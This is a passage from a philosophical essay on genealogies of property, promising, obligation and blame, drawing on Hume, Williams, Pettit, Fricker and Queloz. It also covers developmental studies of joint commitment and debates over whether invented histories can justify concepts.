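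A defender of Hume can answer that the creatures have no claim to justice because they do not mind depending completely on us. On this view, human beings do mind, so they would have reason to resent being left out, and we could not treat them this way. This would make the paternalism less objectionable, but it does not fit what Hume wrote. He requires only that the creatures be unable to make us *feel the effects* of their resentment, and a slave who hates her dependence but cannot fight back meets that condition.

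Hume's own reasoning also has a problem. He says that justice towards the creatures would be useless, but it would be very useful to the creatures themselves, if not to us. He also thinks that people come to disapprove of injustice, even when it does not affect them, by sympathising with its victims. If we can sympathise with a robbed stranger, we can sympathise with a robbed creature, however weak it is. Hume's account of why people first adopt rules of property may well leave the creatures out, but his account of why people approve of those rules gives us a reason to include them.

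### What the agents have to supply

Hume's agents want scarce goods that others can take, care more about some people than about others, and are strong enough to make trouble for anyone who robs them. To have a convention of property, such agents need only recognise that they share an interest in it and expect each other to act on that interest, and they can do both without human feelings.

Promising also requires that the agents have a reason to exchange things at different times and a shared sign for making a promise. They must remember who broke a promise and be able to recognise that person later. If Adam could change his name and face after every harvest, Ruth would have no reason to rely on his promises.

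If agents come to approve of justice itself in the way Hume describes, they must also share each other's distress and care what others think of them. Agents without these feelings could still respect property and keep promises, but, like Hume's "sensible knave", only while doing so served their interests.

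## Obligation, responsibility and blame: Williams, Pettit and Fricker

Hume explains why people respect property and keep promises, but people also have obligations that involve neither. They ought not to kill their neighbours, even though they never promised not to, and someone who sees a child fall into a pond ought to pull her out even if she is a stranger. When people neglect such obligations, others blame them and say that they could have acted differently. Williams asked what obligations are for, Pettit asked how people without moral concepts could come to hold each other responsible, and Fricker asked what people achieve by blaming each other.

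### What people need to count on

In the last chapter of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams distinguishes what is important to a person from what has priority when she decides what to do. A consideration has deliberative priority if she gives it heavy weight compared with other considerations. Being liked may be important to a shy man, for example, but he will probably be liked less if he thinks about it in every conversation.

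It is important to everyone not to be killed or used, and to have some space, belongings and relationships of their own. People can secure these things only if they can rely on others to behave in some ways and not in others. One way to make people reliable is to bring them up to give certain considerations high priority, and in the most serious matters almost absolute priority. Williams thinks obligations are the considerations that people prioritize in this way so that others can rely on them. The people who benefit from these obligations have corresponding rights.

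It is often best if forbidden actions do not come to mind. Williams imagines a man discussing some business rivals who says that of course they could have the rivals killed, but should rule that out from the start. His conclusion is right, but it is alarming that he considered killing them at all. To use invented numbers, if a neighbour considers whether to harm you on 50 occasions, with a 99 per cent chance of deciding correctly each time, there is about a 40 per cent chance that he will get it wrong at least once.

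Williams also explains obligations to help in an emergency. People need to count on help from whoever is there when they are in danger, but nobody could give the same priority to every need in the world. Promises, which Hume explained as a remedy for mistrust, provide what Williams calls "portable reliability". They let people give priority to something that would not otherwise have it, such as being at a certain street corner at noon. It would be odd to promise not to kill someone, because a person who did not already give high priority to not killing could hardly be trusted to keep the promise.

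Williams explains obligation by a very generic need, though he doesn't tell a story about a state of nature here. Any agents who can harm each other and have to live together need some assurance about what the others will do.

### Why Williams rejects the morality system

Williams thinks modern Western culture has turned this useful idea into something much more ambitious, which he calls the morality system. In this system, obligation is the only ethical consideration that ultimately counts, so an obligation can be outweighed only by another obligation. Suppose I have promised to visit a friend, and then get a chance to help an important cause at the same hour. It may be reasonable to break my promise, but according to the morality system I may do so only if I have a stronger obligation to help the cause. That obligation would have to come from a general duty to help good causes. But I would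 have that duty every day, which would make it hard to justify spending an afternoon doing nothing in particular.

According to the morality system, obligations also bind everyone, whatever they care about, and violators deserve blame. This blame is supposed to be perfectly fair, so people can be blamed only for what was entirely up to them, setting aside their upbringing, temperament and luck. Williams thinks that nobody's actions are voluntary in this sense. We can tell whether someone trod on our foot deliberately without settling whether he was ultimately responsible for his character.

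Finally, Williams thinks that the morality system misunderstands people who say "I must", because they can feel this necessity without having an obligation. A painter may conclude that she must finish a picture although she owes it to nobody.

Williams thinks that people could give up the morality system and still have obligations, because any society needs its members to be reliable, while the wish for blame untouched by luck belongs to a particular culture. He admits that most of us share this wish, and does not expect philosophical criticism to make it disappear.

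A defender of the system might reply that obligations have to bind people who do not care about them, because otherwise anyone could escape an obligation by ceasing to care. But telling a man who cares about nobody that he is under an obligation does not make him safer to live with. Communities protect themselves from him by other means, such as laws. The reply is stronger for people who care a little, since blame might lead them to care more.

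### From reports to pledges

Williams describes what obligations do, but not how people who lacked the concept could have arrived at it. Pettit tries to explain this in *The Birth of Ethics*. He imagines a community called Erewhon, after Samuel Butler's novel. The people live in small groups, have roughly equal power and mostly pursue their own interests. They can report facts to each other but have no words for what anyone ought to do. Each wants to be able to rely on the others, and wants them to rely on him when that would benefit him.

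They can report on their own minds as well as on the weather. Suppose that Adam, one of the two farmers from Hume's example, tells Ruth that he seems to intend to help with her harvest tomorrow. If he then stays at home, he can say that he misread his own mind or that he has since changed it. Since either excuse would protect his reputation, Ruth has little reason to count on him.

Adam can make his words more valuable to Ruth by giving up these excuses. If he *avows* the intention, he can no longer say that he misread his mind. He can afford to give up this excuse because he does not need to discover his intentions by watching himself, as Ruth would. He can think about the harvest and make up his mind. If he *pledges* to come, he also gives up the excuse that he changed his mind. (A broken leg would still excuse him.)

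Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Adam would lose 20 sacks of corn over the coming years if his neighbours decided his word was worthless. They would accept an excuse 90 per cent of the time if he only made a report, and 50 per cent of the time if he made an avowal.

| What Adam says | Excuses he keeps | Average loss if he stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Misread his mind, changed his mind | 2 |
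| Avowal | Changed his mind | 10 |
| Pledge | Neither | 20 |

Suppose a fair in town tomorrow would be worth 8 sacks to Adam. He will go if he has only made a report, but not if he has made an avowal. Ruth knows this, so she is more willing to help him today if he avows. Adam therefore has a selfish reason to give up an excuse. He also has a reason not to pledge every time he speaks, because something worth more than 10 sacks might come up.

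People can avow beliefs too. If Adam avows that the ford is safe, he cannot later say that he was mistaken about what he believed, though he can still say that the evidence misled him. It would make little sense for him to pledge the belief, since he would then have to keep it whatever the evidence showed.

In Pettit's account, people then speak for others as well as for themselves. Someone who says "We'll clean the well on Monday" commits the whole group, provided nobody objects. In other cases she speaks for anyone who cares to join, and the group has no fixed membership.

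### How Erewhon acquires "ought" and "could have done otherwise"

Adam has to check that the evidence supports a belief before he can safely avow it, because otherwise he may have to abandon it tomorrow and look unreliable. Likewise, before he avows a desire, he has to check that the thing has features that make it attractive, which Pettit calls desiderata. Suppose Adam avows a desire for a new well because it would shorten everyone's walk. The next morning he is tired and feels no such desire, but the walk is still as long. It is now useful for him to think of the well as *desirable* whether or not he happens to desire it. Pettit argues that people who think this way have begun to consider what they ought to believe and want.

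People can usually share a standard for belief, because what is evidence for one is evidence for all. A shared standard for desire is harder to find, since each parent may want her own child to have the only seat in a boat. To say what is desirable from everyone's point of view, the parents must leave some considerations out. Pettit suggests that they could ignore every consideration that appeals to some people more than to others, or only those that bring people into conflict. Under the second, less drastic option, a parent's wish to read to her own child would still count, because it takes nothing away from other children. Pettit calls the result moral desirability.

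The people of Erewhon also need a way to deal with those who fall short of their shared standards. If they ignored every failure, the standards would mean little, but if they expelled everyone who ever failed, they would soon have nobody left to cooperate with. Pettit thinks that they would come to say "You could have done otherwise", a response between ignoring the failure and expulsion. In saying this, they would claim that the person really was able to do better, tell him that he should have, as a coach might to urge him on after the fact, and reprimand him.

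They would not say it to everyone who fails. Pettit holds that people are fit to be held responsible only if they have an unimpaired and unimpeded capacity to recognise what is desirable and act on it. If someone had locked Adam in a barn on the day of the harvest, it would be false and useless to tell him that he could have come.

Pettit then defines an obligatory option as the most morally desirable of those that are not too demanding to expect of anyone. Suppose a traveller sees a man in a flooded river. Shouting for help would do some good, throwing a rope would do more, and swimming out would do the most but would probably kill the traveller. Since nobody could expect the traveller to swim out, his obligation is to throw the rope.

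### Whether this is more than care for one's reputation

So far, Adam's main reason to keep his pledge is that his neighbours will think badly of him if he doesn't. This sounds more like prudence than morality.

However, when Adam asks whether it would be morally desirable to help Ruth, he has to think about her corn and how much everyone needs it. He cannot count the fact that helping would make him look better than his rivals, because Pettit's filter removes considerations that set people against each other. So concern for reputation explains why people came to have the concept of moral desirability, but it is not part of its content. Similarly, traders in Menger's market accept salt for selfish reasons, but "money" does not mean "what it is selfishly useful to accept".

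It is harder to see why Adam would act on this concept when nobody was watching. Like Williams's hunter, he has little to lose when detection is unlikely, so he can sincerely judge that helping would be desirable and still go to the fair. To be reliable in such cases, the people of Erewhon must care about what is desirable for its own sake. Pettit's strategy of starting from the worst case works only if selfish agents would take this further step.

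The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose commentary appears in the same volume as Pettit's lectures, wants to know how morality actually evolved, which is not Pettit's question. According to David Phillips, who reviewed Pettit's book, the two also disagree about how much altruism to assume at the start. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), Tomasello argues that early humans had to find food together or starve. Partners in a hunt came to think of themselves as a "we" whose members deserved equal respect, and someone who let his partner down felt that he had betrayed this "we". Tomasello distinguishes this feeling from a strategic concern about what others will think.

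This gives Tomasello a more convincing account of why Adam would feel bound when he is alone, but it assumes more, because partners who see each other as equally deserving already have something close to a moral attitude. Pettit's account explains more if it works, but Tomasello's is more likely to be true of human beings.

Pettit's definition of obligation mentions how desirable Adam's options are, but it also leaves out the person to whom he owes something. If Adam breaks his pledge to Ruth, she can complain that he has wronged *her*, whereas a neighbour can complain only that he behaved badly. The earlier account of pledging captures this difference better, because Adam gives up his excuses to Ruth in particular.

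The definition may also be too demanding. Suppose someone with a free afternoon could read a novel or mend an elderly neighbour's fence. If mending the fence is more desirable and not much trouble, then under the definition she has an obligation to do it, and similar obligations could fill her other free afternoons. Williams thought the morality system would take over a person's life in much the same way. Pettit could avoid this by counting a sacrifice of free time as too much to expect once she has done enough, but he would then need to say how much is enough. If obligations exist to make people reliable, they have a natural limit, because her neighbour has to count on her not to break his fence but does not have to count on her to mend it.

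### Fricker on what blame is for

Fricker (2014), in *What's the Point of Blame?*, considers what reproaching people might achieve beyond punishing them. Blame takes very different forms. People may blame themselves for a failed marriage, shout at a friend, or calmly blame the management when they hear on the news that French lorry drivers may strike. A definition that covers all these cases would say only that to blame someone is to find fault with them. Fricker thinks this is probably correct but not very illuminating.

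She therefore starts from one basic kind of blame and tries to explain the others in terms of it. In what she calls Communicative Blame, someone who has been wronged lets the wrongdoer know, with feeling, that he is at fault. Suppose your neighbours promised to look after your dog while you were away, and you come home to find that they never walked him. You might say, "How could you neglect him like that?"

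Fricker compares blame with a warning. If you warn someone that her hot chocolate will burn her tongue, you fully succeed only if she realises that you are warning her. Blame needs the hearer's recognition too, but when you blame your neighbours you also want them to feel remorse, which Fricker describes as a painful understanding of the wrong they have done. It is not enough for them to regret what they did only because you now refuse to water their plants. Someone who cares only about his reputation can regret breaking a pledge but cannot feel remorse for it.

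Fricker concludes that the point of blame is to align the moral understanding of the blamer and the wrongdoer. Sometimes the blamer is the one who has to change. In one of her examples, a woman accuses a close friend of disloyalty, and he answers that he is entitled to his own opinions. She may come to see that she was making too much of it.

Fricker (2025), in the draft lecture *Minimalist Blame*, illustrates this with Jane Austen's *Emma*, in which Mr Knightley gets Emma to see what she did by conceding what is true in her defence. Emma has made a cruel joke about Miss Bates at a picnic. When Mr Knightley reproaches her, she laughs it off and says that Miss Bates probably did not understand, but he replies that Miss Bates understood perfectly. Emma then says that the good and the ridiculous are mixed in Miss Bates. Mr Knightley grants this, and adds that he would mind less if Miss Bates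 were rich, but she is poor and likely to become poorer.

Blame is more difficult when the wrongdoer sees no reason to have acted differently. Fricker develops Williams's suggestion that blame can work as a "proleptic mechanism", treating wrongdoers as if they already had a reason that they do not yet recognise. Suppose your neighbours see nothing wrong with keeping a dog indoors for a weekend, and you reproach them as though they did. If they want your respect, the reproach may make them uneasy, and they may begin to see the dog's boredom as a reason to act differently. Blame can then create the shared reasons that it seems to presuppose. It cannot do this if they do not care what you think of them.

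This power can also do harm. Fricker describes a father who believes that girls should not be educated and blames his daughter for wanting to study. If she cares about his good opinion, she may come to accept his reasons. Aligning two people's understanding is valuable only if they do not end up agreeing on something false or unjust.

In the later lecture, Fricker argues that Communicative Blame does not harm the wrongdoer. Remorse hurts, but it consists in seeing what one has done, and she thinks that seeing a moral fact cannot be a harm. She therefore does not need to show that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. People could then keep blaming each other without the morality system, because they would not need to decide whether an action was voluntary in the pure sense that Williams rejected. The argument works for what Mr Knightley says to Emma, but less well for someone who refuses to have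 anything more to do with her neighbours. Fricker's earlier paper also counts this refusal as a way of communicating blame, and losing a friendly neighbour is a harm whatever one learns from it.

### Whether to start from a real case or an invented one

Fricker used a state-of-nature story in her work on testimonial justice, but she does not use one for blame. She now thinks such stories are a roundabout way of identifying what is basic in a practice, and that philosophers can do this more directly by choosing a basic case from real life, a method she calls paradigm-based explanation. Her basic case of blame is a natural choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) opens with a similar one.

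Fricker's account has to explain the other kinds of blame in terms of communicative blame. Self-blame is easy to explain, because anyone who feels remorse already blames herself. When two friends discuss the lorry drivers, neither expects the management to feel remorse, but each may be trying to bring the other's moral understanding closer to his own. If one of them keeps his opinion to himself, Fricker treats his silent blame as something he could have communicated but chose not to.

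Holgado (2019), in *What's the Point of Silent Blame?*, argues that Fricker fails to connect silent blame to her basic case, and proposes a different basis for the whole practice of blame. People who silently blame the dead are a hard case for Fricker, because they are not withholding something they could have said to the person they blame. She could answer that people usually express this kind of attitude, but then the aim of changing someone's mind looks less essential to blame. Brink and Nelkin (2024), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, want to keep a definition. They think that every case of blame shares a core, and that the many features that often accompany this core explain why accounts like Fricker's are attractive.

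In *When Genealogy Is Called For*, Queloz (2021) accepts that Fricker's method can work but argues that it cannot replace invented stories, because some practices no longer have a basic case. Friedrich Nietzsche listed about a dozen purposes of punishment, including deterrence, and thought that its history had mixed them so thoroughly that nobody could say why people punish now. A genealogist can construct a simple form of such a practice even if no real example survives. Queloz compares a practice to a snowball that breaks up as it rolls downhill, leaving pieces that may together do what the original did, although none of them is its core.

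He also thinks that someone who looks only at real cases can miss a self-effacing function like that of honesty. Queloz's example is loyalty, since people who are loyal only when it benefits them will desert as soon as their interests diverge from the group's. The function of queuing is not self-effacing, because people can see why queues are useful and keep queuing for that reason.

Blame may be more like loyalty in this respect. If your neighbours realised that you were acting hurt only to get your dog walked next time, they would probably feel manipulated rather than sorry. Fricker says that blame, as a kind of speech act, aims to produce remorse, but that the blamer need not have this aim in mind. To see whether blame would still work if everybody had only that aim in mind, though, one has to imagine a community of such people.

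Queloz also points out that a genealogy can derive a sophisticated need from simpler ones, whereas Fricker just starts from the need for people's moral understanding to agree. Williams's account could supply the missing derivation, since people need to rely on each other in situations that nobody has foreseen. If Adam understands *why* it was wrong to leave Ruth's corn in the field, she can expect him to help when her roof blows off, even though he never mentioned roofs. She can't expect that help if he has only learned that he must turn up at harvests.

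### Children, chimpanzees and joint commitment

These accounts do not settle whether living together is enough for creatures to acquire a sense of obligation. Chimpanzees live in groups, know each other individually and form alliances, so researchers have compared them with young children. In *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees do four activities with a human adult. Two were problems that required a partner to solve, and two were games, such as bouncing a block on a small trampoline that both players had to hold. At a set point in each activity, the adult stopped taking part.

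Every child tried at least once to get the adult to start again, for example by gesturing to him. None of the three chimpanzees did. The researchers suggested that the children may have been trying to restore a goal they shared with the adult.

The children may just have wanted to go on playing, so this does not show that they thought the adult was obliged to continue. In a later study, *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009), Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues separated these possibilities. In one condition the adult and the child agreed to play together, and in the other the adult joined the child's game without being asked. In both, the adult then stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds protested, waited or tried to re-engage her more often if there had been an agreement, but the agreement made no difference to how the 24 two-year-olds responded. So the younger children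 in the first experiment probably liked doing things together but did not yet understand commitment.

The evidence about chimpanzees is also weaker than it looks, because there were only three, their partner belonged to another species, and they took no interest in the games. Raphaela Heesen and colleagues (2021) watched apes interact with their own kind. Bonobos exchanged looks or signals before 90 per cent of bouts of play, and chimpanzees before 69 per cent. Bonobos also signalled before breaking off in 92 per cent of cases, and chimpanzees in 86 per cent. People do something similar when they part, although an ape could do it to avoid a fight rather than because it owes its partner anything.

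So the experiments do not support the idea that social life alone is enough for obligation, and the 2006 comparison counts mildly against it. The experiments cannot show what else is needed. Chimpanzees get most of their food on their own, so they may have little need for reliable partners. They may also lack the motives Tomasello describes, and they lack language, which Pettit's people have from the start. In *When minds converse*, Pettit (2025) argues that six characteristically human capacities develop as skills of conversation, so he would not expect chimpanzees to avow or pledge anything.

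### Commitment and reproach without human feelings

Williams assumes the least about the agents. They must be able to harm each other, act on more than one consideration, and give some considerations a settled priority. They do not need a reputation, and could be reliable simply because of their upbringing.

Pettit's agents, like Hume's farmers, also need a lasting identity, because without one they would have no reputation to stake. To commit themselves, they must be able to decide today what they will do tomorrow and stick to it when something better comes up. An agent that reconsidered all its plans every day could report them but not pledge them. Pledging would be unnecessary for an agent that could never change its plans, because others could predict its actions from its reports.

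Fricker's account requires agents who can be moved by reproach. In her earlier paper, the blamer speaks with feeling and the wrongdoer wants the blamer's respect. In the later lecture, the blamer needs only enough force to get the wrongdoer's attention, but the wrongdoer must still be able to feel remorse.

An agent that did not care about anyone's esteem could still treat a complaint as evidence that it had harmed someone and change its behaviour for that reason. If it already gave other people's interests a high priority, a plain report of the harm would be as effective as blame. If it did not, the complaint would change its behaviour only when ignoring it would damage the agent's own interests, and Ruth would be no better off than if Adam regretted only the loss of her help.

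## Whether an invented history can explain or justify a concept

Craig's inquirers, Hume's farmers and the people of Erewhon are invented, so a sceptic may doubt that stories about them explain why real people have the concepts of knowledge, promising or obligation. She may also doubt that any account of where a concept came from, true or invented, could give people a reason to keep using it.

### The blank canvas

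Fricker uses an invented history herself, but she has warned, in a passage that Kusch and McKenna quote, that such stories are notorious for giving philosophers a "blank canvas" for their own theories. For example, someone who thinks that morality exists to keep the peace could imagine quarrelsome people who invent morality to stop their quarrels, and then treat the story as proof of his view.

Kusch and McKenna reply that scientists also use models they know to be false, and have ways of telling good ones from bad. A modeller may leave out whatever makes no difference, deliberately assume something false, or look at only a few kinds of case. Craig does all three. He leaves out what his inquirers eat, imagines a concept of a knower that nobody applies to herself, and concentrates on people who ask each other questions face to face.

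A model needs both internal validity, meaning that the process it describes is plausible, and external validity, meaning that it correctly predicts features of the real thing. To test the internal validity of Craig's story, social theorists can ask whether people really would need a more public concept as they recommended informants to a wider circle. To have external validity, the story should end with a concept that applies to much the same cases as ours. It should also account for what philosophers have noticed about knowledge, such as that every proposed definition has met with counterexamples, or that people hesitate to say they know a lottery ticket will lose.

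These tests restrict which histories a philosopher can invent. Kusch and McKenna accept Williams's complaint about Craig's cooperative inquirers and Fricker's complaint about the missing social groups, but they think a better model can answer both.

External validity is easier to achieve than it sounds, though, because Craig knew what our concept was like before he wrote his story. Kusch and McKenna themselves say that "retrodicts" would be a better word than "predicts". An author can keep adjusting the imagined people until they end up with the right concept. A fit with evidence that the author did not have is more impressive. The research on monkeys tested Craig's story in this way and supported it only in part.

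Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, thinks invented histories compare poorly with idealised models in science. An astronomer can treat every planet as a perfect sphere and ignore the smaller bodies, because she knows from the laws of motion and gravity that this will hardly affect the result. Nobody has comparable laws of society, so it is hard to say how likely a concept is to develop just because it would be useful. Smyth points out that equality between men and women would almost certainly have benefited human societies for thousands of years, but other practices obstructed it. A genealogist can therefore more safely claim that a need pushes people towards a concept than that they will probably arrive at it.

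### How far the story must match the past

Kusch and McKenna differ slightly from Queloz about the order of events in the story. They read Craig's stages as kinds of situation people still meet every day. Someone who wants to cross the ford this morning and needs an answer only for herself is in the state of nature, and someone who recommends the shepherd to strangers is at a later stage. Even so, they think psychologists could test whether children come to understand knowledge in the order Craig's story suggests, and they want its steps to be plausible in light of historical linguistics.

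For Queloz, the order is simply the one in which the concept is easiest to understand. Whether history matters depends on what the genealogist goes on to claim, a point he takes from a later paper by Craig. In the case of money, she could claim any of the following:

- Money now spares traders a long search for partners.
- If money disappeared, traders would soon have reason to bring it back.
- Money has lasted because it spares traders this search.

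She can check what money does now by looking at markets, and she can work out whether it would return by considering what traders would do without it. She needs historical evidence to show that money has *lasted* for this reason. Craig made a claim of this last kind about knowledge when he wrote that there must have been societies whose members had the needs he describes and arrived at his solution. Queloz allows that one could complain about how little evidence Craig offers for this, but adds that a model may be good even if its author used it to claim too much.

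Queloz therefore defines the point, or function, of a concept without mentioning its past. A concept has the point of meeting a need if using the concept tends to have an effect that tends to satisfy the need. Some philosophers of biology instead say that the heart's function is to pump blood because that effect explains why animals have kept their hearts. Queloz thinks such a definition doesn't help us decide whether a concept is worth keeping. A mad king could impose a new concept on a whim, and it could turn out to meet an important need even though nobody had ever kept it for that reason.

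### Why a story about origins might justify anything

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging something by its origin. A rule about washing hands, for example, may be excellent even if it began as a superstition. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who introduced the term in 1934, also used it for the mistake of assuming that whatever is logically simpler must have come first. A genealogist who offers only a model avoids this second mistake, because she does not claim that anything came first.

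As for judging things by their origins, Queloz replies that origins are sometimes relevant. A law owes its authority to the procedure by which a parliament passed it, so anyone who shows that the vote never took place has undermined the law. Knowledge and promising do not depend on a founding act in this way. In their case, the genealogist has to show that people still have the need that gives the concept its point. Slightly simplified, Queloz's argument runs as follows:

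1. Some imagined people, with certain needs and in certain circumstances, face a practical problem.
2. A simple concept would solve it, and they could develop this concept with the abilities they have.
3. They would therefore be likely to develop it, and it would be reasonable for them to use it.
4. We have very similar needs in very similar circumstances.
5. So it is reasonable for us to use our version of the concept, and the best explanation of why we use it is that it meets these needs.
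6. So we have some reason to keep it, unless something else outweighs this reason.

Queloz calls the fourth step the "soft underbelly" of the argument. It is also why he does not commit the genetic fallacy. His conclusion rests on what people need now, and the imagined people only help us see that need. Prescott-Couch (2024), in *The Philosopher as Reverse-Engineer*, argues more bluntly that a state-of-nature story often contains no information about a concept's origin, so nobody can draw a bad inference from that origin. He thinks the word "genealogy" makes this confusion more likely. Hannon, in his review *The Practical Origins of Ideas, by Matthieu Queloz*, would keep that word for causal histories and call the invented ones state-of-nature accounts.

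### Hunters and elves

Smyth attacks the fourth step with an example about hunting. Imagined people who need food will take up hunting, and it is reasonable for them to. We also need food, can make tools, and mostly live within half a day's walk of wild animals. It seems to follow that people in modern Western societies hunt to have a reliable supply of food. This is false, because hardly anyone there needs to hunt.

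Queloz had answered an earlier version of this objection in his book. He argued that a genealogist can begin with needs so general that people are bound to have them, such as the need for information about their surroundings, and derive less obvious needs from these. Smyth objects that any two situations look alike if described vaguely enough. He proposes a stricter rule. If hunting was likely in the story only because food was scarce and nobody would feed those who failed to find any, both facts must still hold before anyone concludes that hunting has the same function today.

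The rule seems right, and the concept of knowledge satisfies it fairly easily. People in Craig's story developed the concept because they had separate information, could not check each other's answers and had to recommend informants to strangers. These conditions are at least as true of a modern city as of a village. The concept of property satisfies the rule less well because Hume's model, as Smyth notes, suits a small society. In a large one, the politicians who help to teach respect for property may have purposes of their own.

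But Smyth thinks that someone who has to study modern society before she can apply the model didn't need the model. If the imagined society and the real one match in every respect that matters, she could have learned what the concept does by studying the real one. He recommends studying how a practice actually developed, especially in recent times, and what it does now. He calls this nonideal empirical genealogy.

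To show how badly a model can mislead, he tells a story about some two hundred elves with skin of five colours. They take turns at every job, so nobody learns to do anything well, and some starve. Then one elf suggests that the Greens should hunt and fish, the Reds look after children, the Browns heal the sick, and so on. The elves prosper, and their colours come to matter a great deal to them. Humans also differ in skin colour and need to divide their labour, and in many Western countries white people are more likely to be managers. Applying the six steps above would lead us to conclude that concepts of race exist to divide labour and that we have some reason to keep them.

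Smyth finds this conclusion offensive, as anyone would. He thinks the story is worthless because we already know where these concepts came from. In *The Racial Contract*, the philosopher Charles Mills used historical sources to argue that Europeans came to think in terms of race because it let them excuse the conquest and slavery they profited from. No improvement to the story about elves would make it a better explanation than Mills's.

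One can also fault the elf story without historical evidence. The elves need some way of dividing labour, but sorting by colour is only one, and they would do better to train whoever showed a talent for splitting wood. Queloz says elsewhere in his book that a genealogy vindicates a practice only if it gives reasons to prefer the practice to its alternatives, including abandoning it. The six steps omit this comparison, so Smyth has found a real gap, though a genealogist can fill it.

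Smyth is right that good records, where they exist, explain more than a fiction does. He adds that concepts whose history we know little about may be very rare, but the concept of knowledge is one of them. It seems to be as old as human society, so historians cannot watch the practice begin or compare societies that have it with societies that don't. Queloz recommends models for this situation.

### Whose needs the concept meets

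A practice can be useful to a group and terrible for some of its members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system of property makes nine people better off by 5 each and a tenth, whom the others own, worse off by 30, so that the group gains 15 in total. Smyth objects that only people, not societies, have reasons, and he thinks an enslaved person would be better off in the chaos that Hume imagined before property. Even if she has a weak reason to support property because she gets a little of the stability it brings, Smyth argues that she could ignore that reason without being at all irrational.

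Queloz accepts part of this. He writes that people who reflect on where their ideas came from may find that an idea addresses problems that others face in oppressing them. But nobody can discover this from a model in which everyone is equal, and the word "we" in the argument makes this difficulty easy to miss. Anyone who wants to know whether a concept serves her own needs has to look at her own society. She may not always have to look at its history, since a slave can tell from her present life what property does to her. Smyth says only that people often cannot find out what a practice does now without looking into its recent past.

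### Whether the argument needs a story

In a 2024 symposium on Queloz's book in the journal *Analysis*, Prescott-Couch asks whether genealogists need a story at all, as McGinn had asked about Williams. He thinks they can simply say that a practice will fail if people engage in it only for its benefits. His example of a direct approach is Charles Beitz's account of human rights, which doesn't rely on imagined people. Beitz holds that in a world of nation states and international organisations, the concept marks out matters serious enough to justify action from outside a country, from aid to military intervention.

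Hannon agrees, and adds that anyone who knows what a concept does can already use that knowledge to defend, criticise or improve the concept. Prescott-Couch reports Queloz's answer that a story is not necessary but lets one explain and understand more. Both sides could be right, because a story may be a good way to discover what a concept does even if nobody needs it to state or defend the result.

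Prescott-Couch also thinks that genealogists miss some of the ways concepts are useful, because they look at concepts one at a time. A Marxist may want a concept of work tied to surplus value, roughly the value that workers produce beyond their wages. Such a concept would be little help in daily life, but it could be useful as part of a theory that helped people understand and escape exploitation.

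He also objects that Hume explains only what justice is for. Many different rules would keep the peace, but people who argue about justice want to know which ones are right. If the genealogist answers that the right rules are those that best satisfy people's needs, she assumes a form of consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend only on results. Many philosophers reject this view, and a genealogy that assumes it gives them no reason to accept it.

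### The authority of a useful concept

Usefulness may also seem to be the wrong kind of reason. If someone paid you to believe that the ford was safe, you would have a reason to want the belief but no evidence for it. Similarly, suppose Adam has promised to help Ruth with her harvest but would rather go to the fair. Telling him that promising is a useful practice seems beside the point, because his reason to help should be that he promised.

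*Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* (Queloz 2022) discusses a closely related difficulty for conceptual engineers, philosophers who try to improve concepts as well as analyse them. They have to show people why they should let an improved concept guide them, which Queloz calls the authority problem. Greater precision or consistency is not generally enough. A physicist may already want her concepts to be precise, but a farmer has no reason to adopt a concept of a neighbour just because it is more exact. Queloz argues that conceptual engineers must attend to what concepts do for people. As Smyth summarises the view, someone has reason to accept a concept if it serves needs, projects and other concerns that she has now and would still endorse after critical reflection.

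In *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), Queloz separates reasons for using a concept from the reasons for action and belief that guide people once they use it. On this distinction, Adam's reason for helping Ruth is that he promised, while the usefulness of promising is a reason for him and his neighbours to have the concept of a promise. That usefulness matters only when someone asks whether they should have the concept, so Adam need not think about it on the morning of the harvest. The comparison with paying someone to hold a belief also fails, because a belief is true or false whatever the payment, whereas a concept, as Queloz notes, is neither.

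Prescott-Couch doubts that the two kinds of reason can be kept separate. He considers Queloz's view that blame serves to coordinate people's moral responses, while the reason to blame someone is that he did wrong. If learning about this function should make people more confident in blame as a whole, then learning that some part of it is useless should make them less confident in that part, since it would be strange if usefulness could only count in a practice's favour. Suppose Adam's village believes that promises made on a holy day are twice as binding, and this does nobody any good. The argument from usefulness supports promising, but it also gives the villagers a reason to drop this belief, however much they care about it.

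A different proposal in *Conceptual Engineering* (2024) defines a concept's function as, roughly, what it lets people do that really matters. The two proposals can differ over slave-owners. Suppose they would endorse their way of life even after reflection, and a concept of race helps them maintain it. The concept then seems to have authority for them on the account in Queloz's paper, but it has none on the 2024 account if what it does for them is worthless or worse. But applying the 2024 account requires already knowing what matters, which a story about needs cannot establish by itself. Queloz does not think we should look for reasons that anyone would have to recognise. In the 2025 book, he looks for the concepts that people now need rather than those that are best absolutely, and suggests that even vagueness or superficiality can be just what they need.

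### Useful, worth using and true

Whether a concept is useful, whether a particular person has reason to use it, and whether the judgements she makes with it are true are three separate questions. A concept of things first seen on a Tuesday would be useless, however many true judgements it allowed. The concept of property was useful to slave-owners, but their slaves had little or no reason to support it. Suppose villagers call a deep pool cursed, which keeps their children from drowning in it. The concept is useful, and the villagers have some reason to teach it as long as they know no better way to keep children away, but the pool is not cursed. Once they see that it is merely deep, the concept of danger will serve the same purpose without the falsehood.

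Prescott-Couch uses a related case against Williams's account of intrinsic value. He imagines a community that believes prayer to Jesus Christ is good in itself. This belief fits well with their other attitudes, and without the practice they would be selfish and quarrelsome. They seem to meet both of Williams's conditions, yet whether such prayer has intrinsic value surely depends on whether Jesus Christ exists. A defender of Williams could answer that prayer makes sense to these people only because they believe Jesus Christ is listening, and that they might give up this belief if they looked honestly at why they hold it. Truthfulness doesn't need a belief of this kind, since a hunter who refuses to deceive his friends has to believe only that they are his friends and are relying on him, and both beliefs are true.

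Whether the shepherd knows that the ford is safe depends on the river and on how he found out, and someone can check. It is less clear what would settle whether Adam owes Ruth his help. If Hume is right that promises bind only because of a convention, Adam owes Ruth his help if the convention exists and he gave his word. Someone who thinks that people would owe each other help and honesty regardless of their conventions will want a further argument, which a story about what people need does not provide.

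## How far the needs depend on what the agents are like

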